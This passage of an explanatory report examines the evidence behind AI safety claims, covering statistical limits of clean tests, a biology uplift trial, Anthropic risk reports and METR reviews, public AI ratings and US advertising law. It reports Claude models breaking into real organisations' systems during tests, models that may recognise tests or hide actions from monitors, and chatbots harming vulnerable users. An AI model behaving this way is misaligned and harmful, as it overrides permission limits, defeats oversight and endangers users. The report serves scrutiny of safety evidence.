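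Newer models have replaced all the named ones as their makers' leading products. Anthropic has withdrawn Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI no longer offers GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Anyone can still run Llama 3, because Meta released it for download. Readers cannot tell which model versions produced the results of METR's second trial.

Findings from an old trial may or may not apply to a newer model. Now that the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 41.3%, it would be wrong to cite METR's slowdown finding against Fable 5.2. But we can't assume that a better model has solved the problems in the medical study, because many of them arose from what people told the chatbot and what they did with its answers. A company that releases a new model every few months could repeat one short trial with a standing panel of users at each release, so that customers could see whether the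 gain had grown along with the benchmark scores.

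## Safety claims for general AI products and the evidence behind them

A seller can support a claim that an AI product is capable by pointing to something it has done, but to support a claim that it is safe, the seller has to show that certain things never happen, or happen very rarely. Much of the evidence for safety therefore consists of tests in which nothing went wrong. "Safe" can also mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

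### Four claims that a product is safe

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Is a randomised trial possible? |
|---|---|---|
| The product rarely gives harmful answers to ordinary users | The rate of harmful answers in a random sample of real conversations, judged by people who don't work for the seller | Yes for common harms, but the worst harms are too rare |
| Its safeguards resist misuse | The results of determined attempts by skilled outsiders to get forbidden help, and records showing that the safeguards were working | Only in part, because real attackers change their methods |
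| It gives no meaningful help towards a dangerous act | How far people get with a harmless stand-in for the act, with and without the product | Yes |
| The model will not itself cause a catastrophe | The limits of its abilities, its behaviour in tests and the quality of the monitoring | No, though experiments can test parts of the argument |

For the first claim, researchers could repeat the medical chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues and count how often each group received harmful advice. The control group matters because people also get bad advice from web searches and friends.

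Averages are less useful for judging safeguards against misuse. If 99 attackers fail but the hundredth succeeds and publishes the method, anyone who reads it can bypass the safeguards. A seller should therefore state how skilled the testers were, how long they tried and the most they achieved.

A company's safety claim can be fair about one kind of risk while its product does badly on another. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes a February 2026 assessment in which Anthropic called the risk from its models' own actions low but not negligible. The same assessment reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 "showed elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some settings where they operated a computer, and that they had helped in small ways with efforts to develop chemical weapons. A customer who heard only "low risk" would not have known about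 the misuse findings.

Buyers also need evidence from routine operation that safeguards are switched on. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised a previous risk assessment for the worse. Tests of a working classifier could not have revealed the gap.

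### What 1,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a tester puts 1,000 questions to a chatbot and finds no harmful answers. If each answer has a chance *p* of being harmful, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

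If a product gives no harmful answers in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.3%, or one in 333. A product with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers in those tests. The limit is 3 divided by the number of tests, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

The next table applies the formula to a product with a million daily users who each have one conversation a day.

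| Tests without a harmful answer | Upper 95% limit | Harmful answers a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But a company that has run 1,000 tests without a harmful answer cannot exclude 3,000 harmful answers a day, or more than a million a year. To show that the product gives fewer than one a year, the company would need about 1.1 billion such tests. Whether 1,000 tests are enough therefore depends on how serious the harm is. A 0.3% rate would be tolerable for mildly misleading recipes but disastrous for encouragement to suicide.

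### How tests differ from daily use

The formula holds only if the test questions are a random sample of what users ask. Even then, the overall rate of harm can be low while the rate in rare situations is high. If 1% of conversations come from people in an emergency, a test of 1,000 typical conversations will include about ten of them. Even if none of those ten answers is harmful, up to 26% of answers in emergencies could be, or 2,600 a day for this product. Testers can include more emergencies, but only if they think of them in advance.

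The tests may also be less independent than they look. A thousand rewordings of 20 questions provide little more evidence than 20 independent tests. If graders spot only a share *s* of harmful answers, the limit rises to about 3/(*sn*), so it doubles when they miss half.

A more unusual problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This was the main point on which METR (2026), the research group that ran the programming trials, disagreed with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, more tests of the same kind will not correct the error.

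Observing real use avoids that problem. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use provides a far larger and more realistic sample than any test, but incidents count only if somebody notices and reports them, so a lack of reports doesn't rule out undetected sabotage.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it is to count rare events. The company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. The search missed a batch of records that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic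 then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Three incidents in 141,000 records is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither rate measures the risk to a customer. The larger collection includes many records in which a model had no opportunity to attack anything, and the models in the smaller one ran without the safeguards that customers get. All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they were not independent. A company that publishes a rate of harm should say what it counted and in how many of those cases the harm could have occurred.

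### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Randomised trials are most useful for testing the claim that a product gives no meaningful help towards a dangerous act. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind, which tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants, most of them undergraduates, worked on harmless stand-in tasks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

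The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use it without AI. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI beforehand. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus. The interval for growing cells was calculated from the published percentages, and the researchers reported the other interval themselves.

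| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |

The trial did not show that AI helped beginners complete the core tasks, but the interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. A company could truthfully say that the trial found no significant difference but could not cite the trial as proof that its model gives no meaningful help.

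As in a non-inferiority trial, the conclusion depends on a margin, here the largest increase in a novice's chance of success that society would tolerate. The result would be inconclusive if experts had agreed in advance that a doubling was dangerous, but a pass if they had set the limit at a tripling. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help counts as meaningful. They designed the trial to detect a benefit from AI, so they did not need such a limit.

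The interval is wide because very few people finished. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If AI makes no difference, ruling out a doubling of the success rate would take more than 600 people in each group, about eight times as many as took part.

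The other results suggest some benefit. People with AI completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. AI most likely provides a modest benefit, though a large one on the full sequence remains possible.

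AI seems to help beginners much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without AI and over 17% with it. (The study's figure of 4.16 times as accurate is a ratio of odds; the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.) In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. Screen-based tests are therefore a poor surrogate for what beginners can do in a laboratory. They overstated how much AI helped there in 2025, and they could understate it if future products use a camera to guide people's hands.

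Participants used versions of the models without safety classifiers, so the trial is evidence about the models' knowledge and not their safeguards. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Newer models may help more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

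### Safety cases and risk reports

Nobody can run a trial of whether a model will cause a catastrophe, so companies have to argue from indirect evidence. A safety case organises such an argument by starting with a claim, such as "the risk of catastrophe from this model is low", dividing it into smaller claims, and giving evidence for each. A reader can then see which evidence the conclusion depends on and what would happen to the conclusion if any of that evidence failed. Engineers have long used safety cases for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants.

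AI companies have begun to publish something similar in risk reports. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models helping to cause a catastrophe through their own actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its makers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims. They include:

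- models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly;
- the expected harm from known misalignment is low;
- severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found is very unlikely;
- the company would probably stop known or occasional misalignment before it led to a catastrophe.

The first claim supports several of the others. Anthropic treats the absence of observed bad behaviour as evidence that there is little of it, which makes sense only if models cannot easily hide what they do.

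A hypothetical calculation shows how much can depend on such a shared assumption. Suppose that testing, monitoring and human review each have a 10% chance of missing a harmful action. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model can conceal the action from all three. The overall chance of missing it rises to about 1 in 20, which is about 50 times as high. Adding a fourth safeguard would hardly change this figure if the model could conceal the action from that one too.

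Anthropic's report acknowledges, among its limitations, that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and might recognise tests more often. Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low". These admissions are informative to a careful reader, but a customer who sees only the rating cannot tell how uncertain it is.

### METR's review of the misalignment section

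Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

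Limited capability is a good reason to call a model low-risk, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is harmless in that respect whatever its goals. But that reason weakens as models become more capable. The report covers models as they stood on 15 July 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Its conclusion does not automatically apply to the newer model, even if the safeguards are the same.

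The public also saw less evidence than the reviewers did. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was relatively light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

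### True conclusions and well-supported ones

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is poor. An expert's best guess may be enough for someone who wants to know whether current models are dangerous, but anyone asking whether the company would notice a dangerous model needs to know how good the company's evidence is.

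In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Anthropic had based the claim partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

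On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response to the review.

A reviewer can also agree with a developer that the overall risk is low but disagree about a warning sign, so a low rating gives the public little information about how soon that rating might change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

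### How companies respond, and who can check

Anthropic mainly defends its secrecy on the grounds that some evidence would help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since faster competitors could increase the risk under review, but it applies less well to evidence about safeguards. Publishing the share of planted test cases that a company's monitoring caught, for example, would reveal little to competitors.

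Anthropic has changed its position on the incidents with real computer systems. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company wrote to the US Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that letter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts that security failed but also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This account is more convincing, because an open connection does not explain why a model uses it to break into somebody's system.

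In a broader reply to critics in October, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points to safety measures that cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological misuse. He says that Anthropic adopted these after "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for weapons. Costly measures are evidence that the company takes the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because a count of blocked attempts leaves out any that succeeded. His remark about the trials is also a reason not to rely on the 2025 laboratory result for newer models.

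Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to check companies' claims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that most claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on safety benchmarks. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety, but wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists could form their own views.

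Others doubt that METR is independent enough to do the checking. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors with such ties might have to withdraw. The ties have not stopped METR from publishing critical reviews, including one the month after Gyges wrote. But unless readers can see the evidence themselves, they cannot tell whether an evaluator without such ties would have found more.

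## Existing AI ratings and the law on advertising claims

Several organisations rate AI companies and products, but none grades the evidence behind a particular claim the way the HFEA does for add-ons. US advertising law comes closer because it requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, but the company doesn't have to show that evidence to its customers.

### Four public ratings

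The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. AILuminate, whose results appear in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, grades how chatbots answer dangerous requests. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments* rate the risk that products pose to children. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scores companies on how much they disclose.

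| Rating | What it grades | Source of the data | Who pays | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | The company | Public documents and an optional company survey | A nonprofit that lives on donations | Twice a year, most recently July 2026 |
| AILuminate | Answers to test prompts | MLCommons' own tests | An industry consortium | No fixed schedule |
| Common Sense Media | A product's risk to children | Its own tests and information from the company | Donors and AI companies | One product at a time, most recently October 2026 |
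| Transparency Index | Disclosures | Company reports and public documents | Stanford and partner institutions | Yearly, most recently December 2025 |

A company can also pay a private auditor to certify that it manages AI systematically, under a standard called ISO/IEC 42001. According to CEPA, a US think tank, Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft hold this certificate for parts of their operations. The certificate shows that a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and documents its decisions, but a company that does all this can still sell a product that works badly.

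### The AI Safety Index and its letter grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each of six areas, and then averaged the six results.

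| Company | Previous grade | July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven experts graded every area, OpenAI received 42 separate grades, and raising about three of them by one step would have kept its C+. Readers can't check how much the experts disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too wide to come from such small differences.

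The experts also decided for themselves how much weight to give each heading, so one could mark a company down mainly for military work and another mainly for weak testing. Someone who wants to know whether a company's coding assistant is reliable learns little from either grade.

Two of the 37 headings measure a company's cooperation and agreement with the institute more than the safety of its products. One gives credit for answering the institute's survey. The other gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

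The index relies mainly on what companies publish. Five of the nine companies returned the survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' statements and often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. A company that withholds bad results might therefore score better than one that publishes them, although it would lose marks for sharing less.

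The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. A twice-yearly grade suits things that change slowly, such as company structure, better than it suits products that change every few months.

Low grades have not obviously made companies more careful. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. It is unclear what they would have done without the index. Meta, however, did publish a fuller safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth.

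### AILuminate's test prompts

MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, has written more than 24,000 test prompts per language for AILuminate. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including suicide, weapons and unqualified medical advice. MLCommons publishes half of them for practice and keeps the other half private for the official test, so that a company cannot train its model on the official prompts. Other AI models judge whether each response breaks the rules.

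The grade mostly depends on a comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons builds from the two small downloadable models that do best on the test. The last column of the table shows the English grades as of September 2025.

| Grade | Rule-breaking responses | Systems with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all responses | 0 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | 4 |
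| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 8 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 2 |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | 1 |

Because the comparison is relative, a grade can change even if the product doesn't. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses break the rules. If the reference system also scores 1%, the chatbot is Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.3%, the same chatbot has more than three times as many violations as the reference and becomes Poor. A relative grade is reasonable for a buyer comparing the safety of rival products, but it does not show whether any of them is safe enough. Only Excellent has a fixed standard, which allows fewer than 12 violations on 12,000 private prompts.

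Ratings also vary with settings and language. Mistral Large was rated Fair on its own and Good with a filter that checks its output, so a customer who sees "Good" but leaves the filter off is using a Fair product. In MLCommons' French results, Mistral Large with its filter was rated Very Good, while Google's Gemma 2 9b was rated Good, down from Very Good in English.

MLCommons acknowledges the limits of these grades. Its tests use single prompts written by experts, so they cannot detect a chatbot that starts giving unsafe answers after an hour of conversation. It also says that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good result does not show that a model is safe. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) goes further and scores benchmarks themselves. It began from a list of problems that the developers of AILuminate's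 predecessor thought could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing those problems for AILuminate.

Limited coverage is the larger problem for buyers. All 15 systems in the English list were 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLCommons (2025) announced grades for more models in May 2025, and it accepts that it needs to update continually and cover as much of the market as possible.

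Companies can also keep their results out of the MLCommons ratings. MLCommons discloses these refusals, and its French page names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose makers had forbidden testing or asked for the results to be left out. Outsiders can't tell whether these systems would have scored badly. Ratings that sellers can refuse will tend to make the market look better than it is. The HFEA, by contrast, doesn't need a clinic's permission to rate an add-on.

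MLCommons has a better rule on advertising. A seller who quotes a grade must name the system, the language, the full benchmark and its version, and the date they looked up the grade. This makes it harder to attach an old grade to a new model. But the seller may quote the overall grade without the grades for individual hazards, so they could advertise a chatbot as "Very Good" even if its grade for suicide is lower.

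MLCommons (2026) has announced a simple risk label for people who buy AI for their organisations, and a testing service for developers. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm are among the backers. Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA helped to write the technical paper, *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025). These companies know how the products work, but they have an interest in a test that their own products can pass.

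MLCommons cites car crash ratings as a precedent, and says that five-star cars went from almost none to over 86% of sales in one large market. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of new laws and better engineering. The ratings also came from a test that every carmaker knew its cars would face.

### Common Sense Media and ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, a US charity that reviews films and games for parents, now runs a Youth AI Safety Institute. Its researchers test AI products by posing as teenagers, often on accounts with child protections switched on, and then rate each product's risk as minimal, low, moderate, high or unacceptable.

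The Youth AI Safety Institute's rating combines the severity of a harm with how often it occurs. The institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the overall mark is not an average, because good homework help should not offset failures in an emergency. A severe harm makes a product unacceptable even if it is rare. The institute also sets a minimum of 95% for recognising clear signs of a crisis.

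On 7 October 2026 the institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, a step worse than the "High Risk" rating that Common Sense Media (2025) had given it a year earlier. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August and promised stronger protections, including alerts to parents. The institute had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in total.

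In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm. But it referred teenagers to outside help in fewer than 75% of the cases in which testers thought it should have, against a standard of 95%. Parents received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts.

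OpenAI disputes this, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI told Axios that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute did get alerts from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the alerts depend on a history of such conversations. But those accounts had also had time to link, so the result fits OpenAI's explanation equally well. Repeating the conversations on new accounts two days after linking them would show which explanation is right.

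OpenAI's answer on crisis referrals is weaker. It says its own data show that under-18 users saw more hotline information during the period. That could happen because more teenagers used ChatGPT, or because ChatGPT showed hotlines to people who didn't need them. The institute asked how often ChatGPT failed to show a hotline to someone who needed one. OpenAI could answer that by having outside clinicians judge a random sample of conversations.

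Google objected to its own "unacceptable" rating in July on different grounds. Common Sense Media's researchers ran more than 2,600 searches while posing as children aged 11 and 15, and found that Google's AI answers missed signs of suicidal thinking and sometimes recommended a disconnected helpline (Common Sense Media (2026)). Google said it could not recreate the findings, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). The charity replied that answers to such serious questions should not vary so much. They could both be right, since a product that fails one time in five will pass most attempts to repeat the failure. Reporting the failure rate and the number of attempts would be more useful to both sides than giving an example.

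Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest help to fund the institute, which says that funders have no influence on its results (Common Sense Media). In January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI backed a proposed law on AI safety for young people, but OpenAI still received the lowest possible mark nine months later. Anthropic's Claude has a "moderate risk" rating, the best of those listed in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Because Anthropic is also a funder, a sceptic may suspect that its money influenced the rating. That suspicion would be easier to dismiss if the institute took no money from companies it rates.

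This scheme comes the closest of the four to checking sellers' claims, because the testers tried each of OpenAI's advertised protections. But it gives the product a single rating, so a parent who reads "unacceptable" cannot tell that the protection against sexual roleplay worked and that the parental alerts are in dispute.

### Scores for disclosure

For the Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere give companies points for publishing information. Google, for example, earned a point for naming the program it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can opt out (Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*). The researchers do not assess how good the opt-out is.

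The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, scored 14. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presents the fall as a decline in openness. Some of it may reflect a harder test and a different group of companies, because the 2025 edition used new questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

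Disclosure matters here mainly because nobody can grade evidence that a company withholds. Liang and Bommasani found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how their models are used and affect people. Evidence of gains or harms to users would be found in the information on use and effects.

### What a low mark costs

None of the four organisations can stop a sale or impose a fine. The Youth AI Safety Institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT, but could not force the company to do either. A poor rating can still lead to bad publicity or lost contracts, especially with schools and other large buyers that have to justify their choices.

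The HFEA's ratings cannot stop a sale either, but a UK patient who checks them will find one official judgement. Someone who looks up ratings for OpenAI will find a "C" from one organisation, a "Good" for an old model from another, and "unacceptable" from a third. The organisations assessed different things, so their ratings don't contradict each other, but few customers will have time to work that out.

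### NICE's evidence standards for digital health

NICE first published its Evidence Standards Framework for digital health technologies in 2019 and extended it to AI in 2022. The framework sets out how much evidence companies and NHS buyers should expect, depending on what a product does and what could go wrong, but it does not grade products.

| Tier | What the product does | An example |
|---|---|---|
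| A | Helps the health service to run, without directly affecting patients' health | Software that schedules appointments |
| B | Informs people or helps them to communicate about health | An app that explains a condition |
| C | Treats or diagnoses a condition, or guides care | Software that reads scans |

NICE sets 21 standards, some of which apply only to higher tiers. A company mainly has to show that a Tier A product is well designed and saves time or money. For Tier C products, NICE also asks for studies showing that the claimed health benefits are real, ideally by comparing the product with current care. Embryo-ranking software would presumably belong in Tier C, because it guides the choice of embryo.

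With tiers, a buyer need not demand a randomised trial of an appointment calendar, but can still ask for a trial of a product whose mistakes could harm a patient. SCAAC has less need for tiers because sellers make the same kind of claim for almost every add-on, that it improves the chance of having a baby.

NICE does not certify that a product meets the framework's standards, so an NHS buyer has to check the company's evidence or find someone who has. The framework also depends on a product having a stated purpose. The same chatbot could fall into Tier A when it drafts a letter, Tier B when it explains diabetes and Tier C when it tells someone whether to go to hospital, and its seller may not know how people will use it.

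### The reasonable-basis rule

In the US, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, set out this principle in a 1972 case about a sunburn product made by Pfizer. A claim can be illegal even if it turns out to be true, because an advertiser who makes it without evidence exposes customers to the risk that it is false.

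The FTC's 1983 policy statement explains how much evidence an advertiser needs. If an advertisement says "tests prove" or "doctors recommend", the company needs at least the support it mentions. Otherwise, the FTC considers the type of claim, the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits to customers if it is true, the cost of gathering the evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. A cheap and harmless product therefore needs less proof than a medical one, much as in NICE's tiers.

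The rule does not cover puffery, meaning vague praise that customers don't take literally. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent" model could well count as puffery, while its claim that the model does many everyday tasks "faster than you can" is easier to test. A company has an incentive to prefer puffery because it sounds better and needs less evidence.

### Workado's 98% accuracy

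Workado, an Arizona company previously called Content at Scale, sold a tool that was supposed to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98% accuracy and told customers that it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

According to the FTC complaint announced in April 2025, the underlying model was trained only to classify academic writing. Independent testing found that it was right 53% of the time on general text, compared with 50% for random guessing.

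The difference matters a lot to someone who acts on the result. Suppose an editor uses the tool to check 100 blog posts, 20 of them written by AI, and the tool is equally accurate on AI-written and human-written posts.

| Accuracy | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flagged posts by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, as advertised | About 20 of 20 | About 2 of 80 | 92% |
| 53%, as tested | About 11 of 20 | About 38 of 80 | 22% |

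At the advertised accuracy, the editor would rarely accuse anyone falsely. At 53%, nearly four in five accusations would be wrong.

Workado's error was to apply a score from academic writing to everything its customers might check. The score might have supported a narrower claim about academic writing. Sellers of general AI products may be tempted to make the same error by quoting a benchmark as if it measured performance on a customer's own work.

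The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado may not claim that such a product is effective unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to email customers about the settlement and report on its compliance each year for four years. Workado did not admit wrongdoing, and the order did not require it to pay anything.

The order was a light penalty for a company that had already made its sales. The FTC can usually seek fines only after a company breaks an order, up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. In 2021, the Supreme Court also removed the FTC's main route to refunds for customers. The email to customers may have been the most useful part of the order, because it corrected the claim for the people who had relied on it.

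### What the FTC has kept and reversed

The FTC under President Trump has continued to enforce the reasonable-basis rule against AI companies. In February 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer" but had never tested whether its work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell past subscribers about the limits of the service. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software meant to replace human sales callers, over its promises about how much money buyers would make.

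In December 2025, however, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order banning the company Rytr from selling a review-writing service. Rytr's writing assistant could generate detailed customer reviews from very little information. The FTC said that the original complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation without good reason. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government had told the agency to review such orders.

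The Rytr reversal does not change the rule that sellers need evidence for their claims, and it does not permit them to exaggerate. The Rytr case was about what customers might do with a product, whereas Workado and DoNotPay had made claims about their own products that they could not support. But the FTC has the staff to pursue only a few companies, and its AI cases have mostly involved small ones.

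In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including large ones such as OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The agency uses such orders to gather evidence and may later publish a study, but receiving one is not an accusation of breaking the law. An executive order that December required the FTC to issue a policy on how the ban on deception applies to AI, and on when that ban overrides state laws that would make models alter truthful answers.

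### Eight states against OpenAI

States have their own laws against deceiving consumers, and most let courts impose penalties for a first offence. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, the states' chief legal officers, sued OpenAI. Florida had sued it in June.

They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people considering suicide or violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

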